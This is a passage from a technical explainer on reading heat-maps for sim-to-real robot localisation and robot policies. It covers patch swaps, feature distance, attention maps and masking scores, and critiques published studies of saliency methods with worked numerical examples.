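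The opposite direction also misses the cause of an error when the door and the cabinet produce it only together. The table gives the change in error, in metres, for each case.

| How the changes mislead the network | Simulated door put into the real image | Simulated cabinet put into the real image | Real door put into the simulated image | Real cabinet put into the simulated image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
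| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | +2.5 | +2.5 |
| Only both together | −2.5 | −2.5 | 0 | 0 |

Replacing patches of a real image with simulated ones shows which differences the failure depends on, and the reverse swap shows which differences can cause it alone. Running both tests takes twice as much computation as running one.

The table also shows that patch scores do not add up to the total gap. Replacing the whole real image with the simulated one would reduce the error by 2.5 metres. The separate scores for the door and the cabinet add up to zero in one case and 5.0 metres in the other, so a developer should not read them as percentages of the gap.

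### Edges that the model never saw

A swapped patch has four straight edges. If the simulated image is slightly brighter or yellower than the real one, a square outline appears that belongs to no object, and convolutional filters respond strongly to outlines. An object that crosses the edge of the patch may also lose half its shape. The network was not trained on such images, so its prediction may change because of the edges alone.

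Poor alignment makes this worse. For the 60-degree camera, turning the simulated view two degrees too far shifts everything by about 8 pixels, a fifth of the width of a patch. A door frame that crosses from the real image into the simulated patch would have a visible step. Jaunet acknowledges that the pairing relied on manual work, rules of thumb and the laser scanner, and may be approximate.

Developers can estimate how much the sharp outline of a swapped patch affects the error by swapping patches where the simulated and real scenes contain the same objects, such as a plain wall. If those swaps typically change the error by 0.3 metres, a change of 0.4 metres elsewhere is little evidence that the patch's contents matter, but a change of 1.8 metres is much stronger evidence. Gradually blending the patch's edges removes the outline but mixes the two images along the border.

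### Feature distance

The third heat-map compares what the network computes from the two images. At each cell of the final feature maps, the simulated image gives a list of values a and the real image gives a list b, with one value per feature map. Jaunet and colleagues multiply two measures of the difference between these lists:

D(i, j) = [1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)] × Σ |a_k − b_k|

The part in square brackets is the cosine distance, which depends on the proportions between the features, not on their overall strength. The sum is the L1 distance, the total of the absolute differences. According to Jaunet and colleagues, the cosine distance favours small changes and the L1 distance tends to produce small spots. They multiply the two as a compromise between marking every change and marking only one place. The table shows how the product behaves with two features.

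| Simulated features | Real features | L1 distance | Cosine distance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (2, 4) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 2) | (2, 1) | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| (10, 20) | (20, 10) | 20 | 0.2 | 4 |
| (0.1, 0) | (0, 0.1) | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |

The faint features in the last row point in completely different directions, so cosine distance alone would give them the highest score in the table. Multiplying by L1 distance keeps such weak signals from dominating the map.

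The heat-map's main weakness is that it does not show pure changes of scale. In the first row, doubling both features gives an L1 distance of 3, but their proportions stay the same, so the cosine distance and the product are zero. The change can still affect the prediction, because the final layer multiplies the features by fixed weights, and doubling the features doubles their contribution.

Brighter light can cause such a change. In a simple convolutional network without constant terms, doubling every pixel value doubles every feature. Most networks do have constant terms, so the effect would not cancel exactly, but the heat-map could understate it. This matters for Sim2RealViz because Jaunet and colleagues found that changing the brightness of the real images moved the predicted positions.

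A region can also be bright because of features that barely affect the predicted coordinates, since the calculation uses neither the output weights nor the reference position. Jaunet and colleagues found that one of the bright areas was where a bicycle had been in the scan but was gone by the time of the drive. The heat shows that the network represents the place differently with and without the bicycle. A patch swap there would show whether the difference affects the error.

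Misalignment can also produce heat, particularly around door frames and other sharp edges. To measure how much, a developer can render two simulated images from the same position, turning the camera two degrees between them, and calculate their feature distance. The scene is the same in both, so all the heat comes from the turn. When a real image is compared with a simulated one, misalignment is enough to explain any region that is no brighter than this.

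### From the image to the floor plan

A heat-map over one image shows where to look in that view. To find places that stand out across a whole drive, Sim2RealViz projects the heat onto the floor plan. It uses the camera's reference position and heading, its field of view and the depth readings to work out where each part of the image lies in the building. For a simple pinhole camera, the calculation is

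s = z(u − u₀) / f

X = x + z cos α + s sin α

Y = y + z sin α − s cos α

where z is the depth, u is the pixel's column, u₀ is the middle column, f is the focal length in pixels, and s is the distance to the right of the camera's line of sight. The camera is at (x, y) and faces in direction α, measured anticlockwise from the x axis.

The tool first shrinks the image to 128 by 128 pixels, which gives the 60-degree camera a focal length of about 111 pixels. Suppose the robot is at (5, 5) facing along the x axis, and a bright pixel lies 25 columns right of centre at a depth of 3 metres. The point it shows is 0.68 metres to the robot's right, so the pixel's heat belongs at about (8, 4.32).

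Sim2RealViz divides the floor plan into a grid of 264 by 264 cells, each about 8 cm wide if the grid exactly covers the 22-metre office. The tool adds each pixel's heat to the nearest cell, then rescales the totals to fit the colour scale.

The projection discards height, so a poster, the fire extinguisher beneath it and the skirting board all fall into the same cell. Walls also collect more heat than floors, because a whole column of pixels can land in one cell of wall, while pixels on the floor spread over many cells. Walls would stand out on the plan even if the heat were uniform across every image. Jaunet suggests adding a three-dimensional view that colours the surfaces, which would keep the height.

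Errors in position and depth also carry over to the plan. A two-degree heading error shifts heat by two cells at a distance of five metres. If an object has vanished since the scan, the position of the heat also depends on which image supplies the depth. Suppose the scan contains a bicycle 3 metres away with a wall 1 metre behind it, and the bicycle is gone on the day of the drive. Depth from the simulated image puts the heat on the bicycle, but depth from the real image puts it on the wall, 12 cells further back. The developer needs to know which depth the tool used before deciding what to inspect.

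Coarse heat-maps make the problem worse at the edges of objects. A bright region that covers both a door frame and the room visible beyond it becomes two patches on the plan, several metres apart.

### Summing and averaging

Adding up heat from many images favours places that the camera saw often. The table compares three cells.

| Cell | Times seen | Heat each time | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
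| A | 50 | 0.2 | 10 | 0.2 |
| B | 5 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| C | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

A has the highest sum, although the heat there is weak every time. If the robot waited in front of a wall for a few seconds, the wall could look like the largest problem in the building. Distance has a similar effect. With the same camera, a cell of wall receives heat from about nine columns of pixels at one metre and about two at five metres.

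Averaging ranks B above A, and this order is more useful for finding places where the simulated and real images differ strongly. But it also ranks C first because of a single view, which could be a blurred frame or a bad depth reading. As with failure rates on an error map, developers need to see the number of views beside the average, and views from separate passes are stronger evidence than neighbouring frames.

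The sum is still useful if the robot will drive the same route at the same speed every day, because it shows which places produce the most heat over that route. Jaunet and colleagues illustrate different ways of combining the heat, but in the text they describe summing it.

### Normalisation

A colour scale needs a lowest and a highest value. The usual way to fit heat values to it is

h′ = (h − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

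which turns the lowest value into 0 and the highest into 1. What the colours mean depends on whether the minimum and maximum come from one image or from a whole dataset.

If the minimum and maximum used for scaling come from a single image, every image has a red area, as every error map does when the software fits the scale to each map. The developer can then compare regions within an image but can't tell whether one image has a larger gap than another. Scaling also moves the zero point of signed values. In the earlier example, the contributions to x run from −5 to +6, so zero becomes 0.45, which is roughly green on Sim2RealViz's colour scale. The window's strong westward push becomes dark blue, as if the window had no influence.

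Normalising each frame's heat-map before projecting it onto the floor plan causes a further error. Suppose ten frames show almost no difference between simulation and reality, each with a maximum heat of 0.01, and one frame has a maximum of 5. If the tool first stretches each frame to a range of 0 to 1, the ten frames can together add 10 to a cell on the plan, while the frame with the large difference can add only 1. The tool should project the raw values first and normalise last.

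Using one colour scale for a whole dataset makes colours comparable between images and places, but one extreme value can push all the others to the bottom of the scale. If a single bad depth reading produces a heat of 50 and all other values are below 5, the rest of the building appears in only the lowest tenth of the colours. Setting the top of the scale at the 99th percentile prevents this, provided the display marks the values above it.

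Heat-maps normalised over a whole dataset still cannot be compared across datasets or model variants, because each has its own maximum. Suppose one place has a heat of 10 and everywhere else has 2, and after retraining every place has 6. The original red spot no longer stands out on the normalised map, so the developer may think that the gap has closed, although the heat has tripled almost everywhere. Similarly, the more even colours in the map made after Jaunet and colleagues edited the simulator do not show whether the distances became smaller overall.

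Printing the raw values would be enough to compare two maps from the same model, but not maps from two variants. One network may produce larger features than the other, which raises the L1 distance and therefore the product. To compare variants, a developer can divide each one's feature distances by the average distance the same network gives for two simulated images taken two degrees apart. A value of 3 then means three times the average effect of a two-degree turn, whichever variant produced it.

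Patch swaps do not need this step because their scores are already in metres. If the colour limits are fixed at, say, −2 and +2 metres, a developer can compare scores between images, drives and model variants.

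## Whether a heat-map explains a failure

A heat-map can lead a developer to make two inferences, either of which may be wrong. If a doorway is bright on the heat-map, the developer can easily infer that it caused the robot to get lost, and then that fixing it will help.

For example, the bicycle disappeared from the office after the scan, but heat at its old position does not show that its absence affected the prediction. Even if the missing bicycle did cause an error of two metres, deleting it from the simulator and retraining might not help much, because few images show that spot and the retrained network could start to rely on another object that has moved.

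### Claims about game-playing agents

Early evidence on the first inference comes from *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019), which examined how researchers used heat-maps to explain agents that had learned to play Atari games by trial and error. Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers and found 46 claims based on heat-maps in 11 of them. In all 46, researchers took a bright area to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they went on to explain the agent's behaviour. Only three claims came with any further experiment. One claim was that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy. Atrey and colleagues object that it is unclear how anyone could show such a claim to be false.

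They then tested three explanations using versions of the games in which they could move objects or change the score directly. The game drew each altered scene, so the changes left no blurred or blanked-out patches. They made three types of heat-map for each scene, based on gradients, on blurring small areas and on hiding whole objects.

The first test used Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Good players open a tunnel through the bricks so the ball can bounce around behind them. The heat-map was bright at the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the heat should have followed the tunnel when the bricks moved sideways. Instead, the heat faded when the bricks moved left and grew stronger when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle left as well did not restore the original pattern.

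The second test used Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. On the heat-maps, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways, including freezing it, counting it down from 3,000 and replacing it with random numbers. All four changed how many points the agent earned, usually because it died earlier, but the heat on the score stayed much the same. The correlation between the change in points and the change in heat was between 0.04 and 0.27.

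The third test was whether enemies in Amidar became brighter on the heat-map as they approached the player, as they seemed to when people watched the game. In 1,000 frames of ordinary play, distance and heat had a modest correlation of −0.28 for one of the five enemies. When the researchers moved that enemy closer or further away, the correlation was −0.03. Something else that varied during play probably produced the earlier correlation.

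These results count against the explanations more than against the heat-maps. Tampering with the score changed how well the Amidar agent played, so the heat-map had marked a relevant region. It could not show what the agent used the score for or which changes would do harm. Atrey and colleagues recommend stating in each explanation what is bright, what the agent has supposedly learned and what behaviour should result. For the left-hand corridor in the office, a developer might write that the boundary between wall and floor is bright, that the network has learned to recognise the wooden strip, and that it will therefore confuse the corridors if the strip is covered. Covering the strip could then show that the explanation is false.

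### Planted cues

Nobody knew in advance what the Atari agents had learned. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) avoided that problem by planting the cues themselves. In one experiment, they trained a network to estimate age groups from X-rays of hands and pasted a hospital tag onto the training images of the youngest group, so the network could recognise that group by the tag. Other experiments used a striped pattern or a blurred background, and the team repeated the tests with X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs.

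The researchers checked that each network used its cue by adding the cue to images that the network had assigned to other groups. They counted a network as dependent if it then moved more than 85% of these images to the cue's group, and as normal if no cue made it move 10% or more.

The team compared heat-maps by structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. They called 0.2 to 0.4 weak, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and anything above 0.75 high. The table gives results for the hospital tag on hand X-rays, where the ideal map has heat only on the tag. All four methods start from gradients, which measure how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly.

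| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent network on tagged images, compared with the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Dependent and normal networks on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Normal network on tagged images, compared with the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The first row covers a developer who already suspects the tag and has images that contain it. The heat-maps did fairly well in this case, but they did poorly with the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

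The second row covers a developer who does not know about the tag and looks only at images without it. A high value means the faulty network's heat-maps look normal. Guided Backprop did best in the first row but does worst in this one. The other three methods score below 0.4, so their maps differed between the two networks. That difference may not help a developer, because the maps of two normal networks trained from different random weights may differ just as much. Nothing in the maps would point to a tag that isn't in the image, either.

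The last row measures false alarms. The normal network did not use the tag, but its heat-maps still resembled the ideal map for a network that did. For the plain gradient method on dog photographs, the normal network's maps resembled the ideal map more closely (0.76) than the dependent network's did (0.71). A developer who saw heat on a tag could not tell from these maps whether the network relied on it. In an accompanying study of 200 people, those who saw heat-maps did not clearly reject the faulty network, even after a warning about such cues.

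### What a trained classifier can find in a heat-map

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that these measures are hard to interpret. They calculated the structural similarity between heat-maps of pure noise and the ideal map. The noise scored 0.965, where a perfect heat-map scores 1. Adebayo and colleagues had reported almost no similarity between two images of random noise, so the result probably depends on how large the values are compared with the range set in the formula. Whatever the cause, a value such as 0.56 means little without a baseline from the same kind of map.

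Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human reader with a classifier. For each planted cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They made heat-maps from 70 networks of each kind and trained the classifier to tell the two groups apart. They then tested it on heat-maps of new images from the remaining 60 networks. The score is the classifier's accuracy, and 50% means it found nothing useful in the heat-maps.

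The table shows the classifier's accuracy on heat-maps from networks trained on simple drawn shapes. The cue was a small square, a stripe or noise across the whole image.

| Planted cue | All images | Images of the cue's class, without the cue | Images of other classes, without the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Stripe | 83% | 90% | 69% |
| Noise | 72% | 86% | 61% |

The classifier could often recognise a faulty network even when the cue was missing from the image. One plausible reason is that a network trained to detect a square in the corner still reacts to that corner when the square is absent. Cardozo and colleagues therefore conclude that heat-maps contain more information about hidden cues than people get from them.

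This is only a partial answer to Adebayo and colleagues. The classifier learned from 140 labelled networks, half of which relied on the same cue it later had to detect. A developer with a single network and an unknown fault has no such collection. Even with one, the classifier would show that the network was faulty without identifying the cue. The result gives researchers a reason to build better ways of reading heat-maps, but it doesn't make a developer's own reading more reliable.

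### Attention maps

Work from 2025 and 2026 takes the same question to robot policies. Many of these are transformers, which divide an image into patches and turn each patch into a list of numbers called a token. Tokens exchange information through a mechanism called attention. When the policy computes an action, the action's token compares its query q with the key k_j of every token it can read, including those for the image and the instruction:

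α_j = exp(q · k_j / √d) / Σ exp(q · k_m / √d)

output = Σ α_j v_j

Here d is the length of the query, and v_j is the value, the information that token j passes on. The weights α_j add up to 1. An attention map shows the weights that the action tokens give to the image patches, usually averaged over several layers and over the heads (parallel calculations) in each layer.

A patch's influence on the output depends on its value as well as its attention weight, so a patch with a large weight can have little influence. Suppose a patch of wall has a weight of 0.7 and a value of 0.1, while the gripper has a weight of 0.3 and a value of 2. The wall contributes 0.07 to the output and the gripper contributes 0.6. The wall is more than twice as bright on the attention map, although the gripper contributes more than eight times as much.

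A bright patch may also carry information from somewhere else, because tokens exchange information in every layer. By the later layers, the token for a corner of the table may contain information about the cup or the written instruction. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) blocked selected attention links in π0.5, a vision-language-action model, and measured its success on simulated tasks. Stopping the action tokens from reading the instruction reduced success only from 96.9% to 95.6%. Stopping the image and instruction tokens from reading each other, before the policy chose an action, reduced it to 40.0%. One explanation is that the image tokens had already absorbed much of the instruction, so the action tokens rarely needed to read it directly. Heat on an image patch would then partly reflect the instruction.

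Software usually scales the colours of an attention map so that the largest weight looks bright, so the map can have bright areas even when the image hardly matters. *Embodied Interpretability* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the actions of some policies follow a similar trend when the whole image is masked. With this scaling, an attention map for such a policy would still have a bright area.

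### Hiding the robot, the target and the background

Shi and colleagues tested which regions a policy needs by hiding parts of the camera image throughout each attempt and counting how often the policy still succeeded. They hid the target object, the gripper, the whole robot, the robot without its gripper, or the background, and filled the hidden area in one of three ways. Filling it with the colour of the surroundings makes an object nearly disappear. Solid black removes colour and texture but leaves a silhouette, and a coarse mosaic keeps the rough shape and some of the colour.

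The table shows by how many percentage points each mask lowered the success rate, averaged over four sets of tasks in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark. With nothing hidden, π0.5 succeeded in 86.6% of attempts and OpenVLA, another vision-language-action model, in 69.5%.

| Hidden region | π0.5, surrounding colour | π0.5, black | π0.5, mosaic | OpenVLA, surrounding colour | OpenVLA, black | OpenVLA, mosaic |
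|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target object | 76.5 | 45.9 | 29.2 | 47.8 | 16.3 | 13.9 |
| Gripper | 52.9 | 6.7 | 12.5 | 52.3 | 8.7 | 34.5 |
| Whole robot | 56.3 | 14.5 | 18.6 | 69.4 | 66.0 | 66.9 |
| Robot without gripper | 7.0 | 4.9 | 2.5 | 46.5 | 47.8 | 39.6 |
| Background | – | 25.3 | 7.8 | – | 30.0 | 2.8 |

The choice of fill can reverse the conclusion. On the tasks that vary the object, π0.5 normally succeeded in 95.6% of attempts. Its success rate fell to 3.2% when the gripper was filled in to blend into its surroundings, but was 97.4% when the gripper was filled in black. Testing only one fill could therefore make the gripper seem either essential or irrelevant. A likely explanation is that π0.5 relies on seeing where the gripper is but depends little on what it looks like.

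The mosaic did more harm than black to both policies, and four times as much to OpenVLA, even though it leaves more of the gripper visible. If only the missing information mattered, it should have done less. The blocky pattern itself may have disrupted the policies, in which case part of the drop comes from the test.

These experiments also measure what a policy needs to succeed, which is different from what makes it fail. Hiding the target object lowered π0.5's performance by up to 76.5 points, but this does not show that target objects cause its ordinary failures.

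### Where attention and masking disagree

Shi and colleagues also measured attention on LIBERO-10, the set with the longest tasks. The next table shows these measurements alongside the masking results for the same tasks.

| Measure on LIBERO-10 | π0.5 | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Share of image attention on the robot and task objects | 63% | 59% |
| Brightest patch lies on the robot or a task object | 63% of steps | 96% of steps |
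| Success with nothing hidden | 75.0% | 54.3% |
| Success with the robot black except for its gripper | 58.4% | 11.7% |
| Success with a black background | 41.0% | 26.3% |
| Success with a mosaic background | 57.8% | 48.0% |

Painting the robot's arm black reduced π0.5's successes by about a fifth and OpenVLA's by almost four-fifths. This difference doesn't show in the attention maps, where the two policies give almost the same share of attention to the robot and the task objects, and so seem to depend on them about equally.

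The position of the brightest patch is also a poor guide to how much a model depends on the background. The patch lies outside the robot and the task objects in more than a third of steps for π0.5, compared with 4% for OpenVLA, which suggests that π0.5 depends far more on the background. π0.5 did lose a larger share of its successes with a mosaic background (23%, compared with 12%), but OpenVLA lost slightly more with a black one (52%, compared with 45%).

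Some measures of attention also need a baseline. Shi and colleagues measured how much the brightest 10% of patches overlapped with a region, dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover. In both policies, the overlap was higher for the robot and objects together than for the objects alone, so Shi and colleagues conclude that attention goes to the wider area in which the robot and objects interact. But a larger region would have a higher overlap even if the bright patches fell at random. The expected overlap would be about 0.03 if the objects covered 5% of the image, and about 0.08 if the robot and objects together covered 30%. The measured values, roughly 0.14 to 0.22, are well above these examples, so attention probably does favour the robot and objects. The increase from one region to the other is weaker evidence that the robot itself attracts attention.

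### The Interventional Significance Score

Zhang and colleagues built a heat-map from the effect of masking instead of from attention weights. They call it the Interventional Significance Score and calculate it for a single moment of an attempt as follows.

1. Give the policy the normal camera images and record the action a\*.
2. Make a blurred copy of the images.
3. Choose a random set of patches and replace them with their blurred versions.
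4. Run the policy on the result and calculate the squared difference between the new action and a\*.
5. Add this difference to the score of every patch that was blurred.
6. Repeat with 100 random sets, then divide by the number of times that each patch should have been blurred on average.

The score of patch i is therefore

S_i = Σ_k (1 − m_ik) ‖a_k − a\*‖² / (N(1 − p))

where N is the number of random sets, a_k is the action for set k, m_ik is 0 if the set blurs the patch and 1 if it does not, and 1 − p is the probability of blurring. The best setting in the paper is p = 0.3. In the formula this would blur 70% of the patches, but the paper's table of settings calls p the masking ratio, which would mean 30%. Anyone repeating the work would need to check the code.

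Testing patches separately would take 768 runs of the policy for each moment, because there are three cameras with 256 patches each. The random sets reduce this to 100 runs. The calculation still takes 5.2 seconds, compared with 0.08 seconds for an ordinary prediction, so developers can use it only on recorded attempts.

Even a patch that has no effect gets a positive score, because other patches are hidden at the same time. Suppose that only one patch matters, that hiding it produces a squared change of 1 in the action, and that each random set hides 30% of the patches. On average, the important patch scores 1 and every other patch scores 0.3, because 30% of the sets that hide an irrelevant patch also hide the important one. With 100 sets, the irrelevant patches' scores also vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.1. Developers can compare patches by rank, but a score above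 zero does not show that a patch matters.

The squared difference also rises with any change of action, whether or not the change affects success. If the arm can pass a cup on either side, blurring a shadow might make it switch from left to right. The shadow then gets a high score, although both routes succeed. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes one dominant way of doing the task. π0.5 starts each prediction from random numbers, so some of the measured difference will come from chance unless the developer uses the same random numbers with and without the mask.

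To compare the score with attention maps, Zhang and colleagues altered the background in 1,000 recorded attempts and measured how closely changes in the heat-map tracked changes in the action. The correlation was 0.64 to 0.78 for their score and 0.49 to 0.64 for attention. The test favours their score because the score is itself calculated from changes in the action.

### The Nuisance Mass Ratio

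The Nuisance Mass Ratio turns this heat-map into one number, the share of the highest-scoring patches that lie in parts of the image irrelevant to the task:

ratio = (highest-scoring patches in irrelevant areas) / (all highest-scoring patches)

Zhang and colleagues use exact outlines from the simulator to divide each image into the robot, the objects and surfaces that the task needs, and everything else, such as walls, reflections and unrelated objects. They then calculate the fraction of the heat-map's top 10% of patches that fall in the last group. If the top 10% in one camera image is 26 patches and 13 of them fall in that group, all on the wall, the ratio is 0.5. A high ratio is supposed to show that the policy relies on accidental features of the scene.

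The ratio depends partly on the size of the irrelevant area, because heat spread at random would give a ratio equal to that area's share of the image. In one example, Zhang and colleagues altered the images from one moment of a jar-closing task in four ways. The ratio was 0.02 to 0.15 for the robot's wrist camera and 0.24 to 0.56 for the front camera. A wrist camera usually captures little besides the gripper and the object, so its ratio would tend to be low even for a policy that relied on accidental features. Dividing the ratio by the irrelevant area's share of the image would allow a fairer comparison between cameras.

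The size of the relevant area matters too. If the gripper and the target cover only 10 patches, at least 16 of the top 26 patches must lie elsewhere, and some of them will probably be on the wall even if the policy ignores it.

### Testing the correlation with success

Zhang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.77 between this ratio and success, so policies succeeded less often on tasks where the ratio was high. They tested π0.5 on 41 simulated tasks with five random seeds each. Each of the 205 data points is the success rate over 25 attempts at one task with one seed.

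The correlation of −0.77 is the strongest of five results, from cut-offs of 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20% for the highest-scoring patches. Reporting the strongest probably exaggerates the correlation only slightly, since the same heat-maps produced all five results and the correlation was negative at every cut-off. Repeating the test on new tasks with the cut-off fixed at 10% would show how much it is exaggerated.

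Pooling the seeds affects the uncertainty more. The five results for one task are not independent, because they share the same task and policy. If all 205 points were independent, the 95% interval for the correlation would run from −0.71 to −0.82. With the 41 tasks as the sample, it runs from about −0.61 to −0.87. The relationship is still clearly negative, but its strength is less certain.

A more serious problem is that the correlation combines two groups of tasks. The policy had trained on 18 of the tasks and succeeded in 59% of its attempts at them. It had never seen the other 23 and succeeded in 24% of its attempts at those. Suppose the ratio were 0.2 for every familiar task and 0.4 for every new one, and success rates varied within each group with a standard deviation of 25 points. The correlation across all the tasks would be about −0.57, even though the ratio would not help predict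 which tasks within either group the policy does well. Reporting the correlation separately for each group would show how much of the −0.77 comes from the difference between the groups.

Task difficulty could also produce the correlation within a group. Small objects are hard to grasp, which lowers success, and they cover few patches, which raises the ratio for the reason given above. A task with small objects would then have a high ratio and low success even if the policy never used the background. Comparing several policies on the same task would remove this problem by holding the objects, cameras and difficulty constant, but the published test covers only one policy.

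Zhang and colleagues measured both the ratio and success in simulation, so their result does not show that the ratio predicts success on a real robot. The ratio would also be harder to calculate on a real robot, because software would have to find the outlines of the objects, and its mistakes would change the ratio. For now, the ratio is a promising way to choose which tasks to look at first, but a high value does not establish that the background caused the failures.

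### Similar attention in simulation and reality

Attention maps can also compare simulated images with real ones. *REALM* (Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues, 2025) uses them this way to support its simulator, which other researchers later included in the three-simulator comparison described earlier. Most of the paper's evidence comes from nearly 800 pairs of real and simulated attempts, covering three policies, seven tasks and five kinds of change to the scene or the objects. Scores in simulation and reality were strongly correlated, overall and for each kind of change.

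Those scores combine the effects of images and motion. To examine the images alone, Sedlacek and colleagues replayed one recorded robot movement in the real scene and in its simulated copy. They gave both videos, of about 280 frames, to the policy π0 and compared its attention maps. The average cosine similarity was 0.85, where 1 means the maps have the same pattern. They conclude that simulated images alone are not enough to drastically change the policy's predictions.

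The number is hard to interpret without a baseline. Attention weights are never negative, so any weight that two maps spread over the same patches raises their similarity. Take two maps of 100 patches, each with one patch at 5 and the other 99 at 1, and put the bright patch in a different place in each. Their cosine similarity is

(98 × 1 + 2 × 5) / (99 × 1 + 25) = 108 / 124 ≈ 0.87

These maps have their brightest patches in different places but score higher than 0.85. Actual attention maps have a different distribution of weights, so the example does not show that the simulated and real maps disagreed, only that 0.85 could be a low score. The similarity between real frames from unrelated tasks would give a lower reference point for judging the score, and the similarity between two real recordings of the same movement would give an upper one.

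Even identical attention maps would not guarantee identical actions. The weights show where the policy takes information from, but a change of lighting could alter the values stored there. The actions could also agree when the maps differ, if two patches contain the same information. A developer can compare the actions directly by giving the policy each pair of frames from the same videos and measuring the difference between the two predicted actions. This difference is the prediction gap for a policy. Jain and colleagues' test, which fed simulated images to a policy controlling a real arm, went further because it measured the effect on the policy's performance.

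The replay also covers only one successful movement. A policy that reaches slightly too far in simulation will soon receive images that are not in the replay, and its attention may differ on those. Similar attention is therefore weak evidence that the visual gap is small. A sharp drop in similarity in one scene would be more useful, because the developer would know which images to check.

### What each heat-map supports

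The table gives the claim that a bright region supports in each kind of heat-map, and the main question that it leaves open.

| Heat-map | What a bright region supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Activation map | Features near this region contributed strongly to the output, provided the final layers allow an exact breakdown | Whether the contribution made the output better or worse |
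| Gradient map | Small changes to these pixels would change the output | Whether moving or removing the whole object would change it |
| Feature distance | The network represents this region differently in the simulated and real images | Whether the difference affects the output |
| Attention map | The action tokens gave this position a large weight | What information they took from it, and whether the action depended on it |
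| Interventional Significance Score | The action tends to change more when blur hides this region than when it hides others | Whether the change makes the attempt more likely to fail |
| Patch swap | Replacing this region with its simulated version changes the error on this image | Which difference inside the patch is responsible, and how much of the effect comes from the patch's edges |

The patch swap comes closest to explaining a failure, because it starts from an image that the model got wrong and tests whether the error shrinks, but its result applies only to that image.

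For any of these heat-maps, the developer should also look at images that the model gets right. Suppose the heat-maps highlight a door in 30 of 40 failures. If they also highlight it in 120 of 160 successes, the share is 75% in both groups, so the highlighting does not distinguish failures from successes. If they highlight it in only 16 of the successes, or 10%, the door is much more likely to be contributing to the failures. The failures might still share something else, such as evening light, and the developer would not yet know whether adding closed doors to the training data would reduce them.

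## Testing a suspected cause by changing the image or the simulator

An intervention is a deliberate change made to test a suspected cause. Jaunet and colleagues report two in their case studies of Sim2RealViz. In one they altered the real images, and in the other they removed objects from the simulator and retrained the network.

### Images from the right half of the office

The first case study concerns the real images from the right half of the office that the vanilla network placed in the left half. The network located the matching simulated images correctly. Jaunet and colleagues suspected regression to the mean, a tendency to predict the average position when the network finds nothing useful in an image. Training encourages this habit. If a network had to give the same answer c for every image, its squared position error

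Σ ‖c − p_i\*‖²

would be smallest with c at the average of the training positions, which lies near the middle of the office if the images cover it evenly.

To test their hypothesis, Jaunet and colleagues set every colour and depth value to zero. The network predicted the same position in the middle of the office for all of these black images, and the team took this as support for the hypothesis.

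A trained network of this kind gives the same output whenever it receives the same input, so the constant prediction was inevitable. The predicted location is more informative, because it shows where the network predicts the robot to be when it has no information. But real images from the right half do contain information, and the test does not show that the network fails to use it.

The pattern of errors also fits the hypothesis poorly. A steady pull towards the average position c would give

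p_real = c + s(p\* − c)

with s between 0 and 1. Suppose the average is 11 metres from the west wall and s is 0.4. The network would place a robot at 19 metres at 14.2, and a robot at 3 metres at 7.8. Both predictions move towards the middle, but neither crosses it. The vanilla network placed right-half images in the left half, so something else must have pushed them past the middle.

The dataAug network fits the hypothesis better because it placed images from the right-hand corridor in the middle of the building. But it did well in the left-hand corridor, so any pull towards the average can only affect places the network fails to recognise.

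Fading the real images to black in small steps would be a better test. If the network falls back on the average as information disappears, its predictions should move steadily towards the middle.

### What the brightness change shows

Jaunet and colleagues also adjusted brightness alone. Darkening images from the right-hand corridor moved the vanilla network's predictions further into the left half. Making the images 15% brighter moved predictions into the right half, where they belonged, and improved overall performance by 1.5%.

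The predictions moved one way with darker images and the other way with brighter ones, which is good evidence that brightness affects where the network places these images. The test does not support regression to the mean, because darkening brings an image closer to black, which under that explanation should have moved the predictions towards the middle. The comparison with the black images is inexact if the brightness filter changed only the colour values, since the black images had no depth either.

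The paper is unclear about which images the team brightened to get the 1.5%. The text refers to those from the right-hand corridor, but a figure caption refers to every real image. A robot could apply the same filter to every image, but it would already need to know where it was to brighten only the images from the right-hand corridor.

The overall figure could also hide losses. If the 1.5% means percentage points and the corridor supplies 15% of the images, a gain of 10 points in the corridor with no change elsewhere would raise the overall score by 1.5 points. A gain of 20 points in the corridor and a loss of about 1.8 points everywhere else would raise it by the same amount.

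The improvement has at least two possible explanations. The real images may be darker than the simulated ones, in which case brightening them corrects a mismatch. Or the network may have learned that bright images usually come from the right half, perhaps because that side was sunnier on the day of the scan. Brightening would then move every prediction to the right, whether or not that made it more accurate.

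Brightening images from the left-hand corridor would help separate these explanations. If the network uses brightness as a clue to location, its predictions for those images should move to the right and become worse. A developer can also compare the average brightness of each real image with that of its simulated counterpart. If the two are about equal in the right-hand corridor, a general lack of light is unlikely to be the cause.

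### Removing objects from the simulator

The second case study began with the feature-distance heat-map on the floor plan. Several areas were red, including the spot where the missing bicycle had stood. Other red areas contained furniture that had changed or objects that the simulator rendered badly, such as a fire extinguisher.

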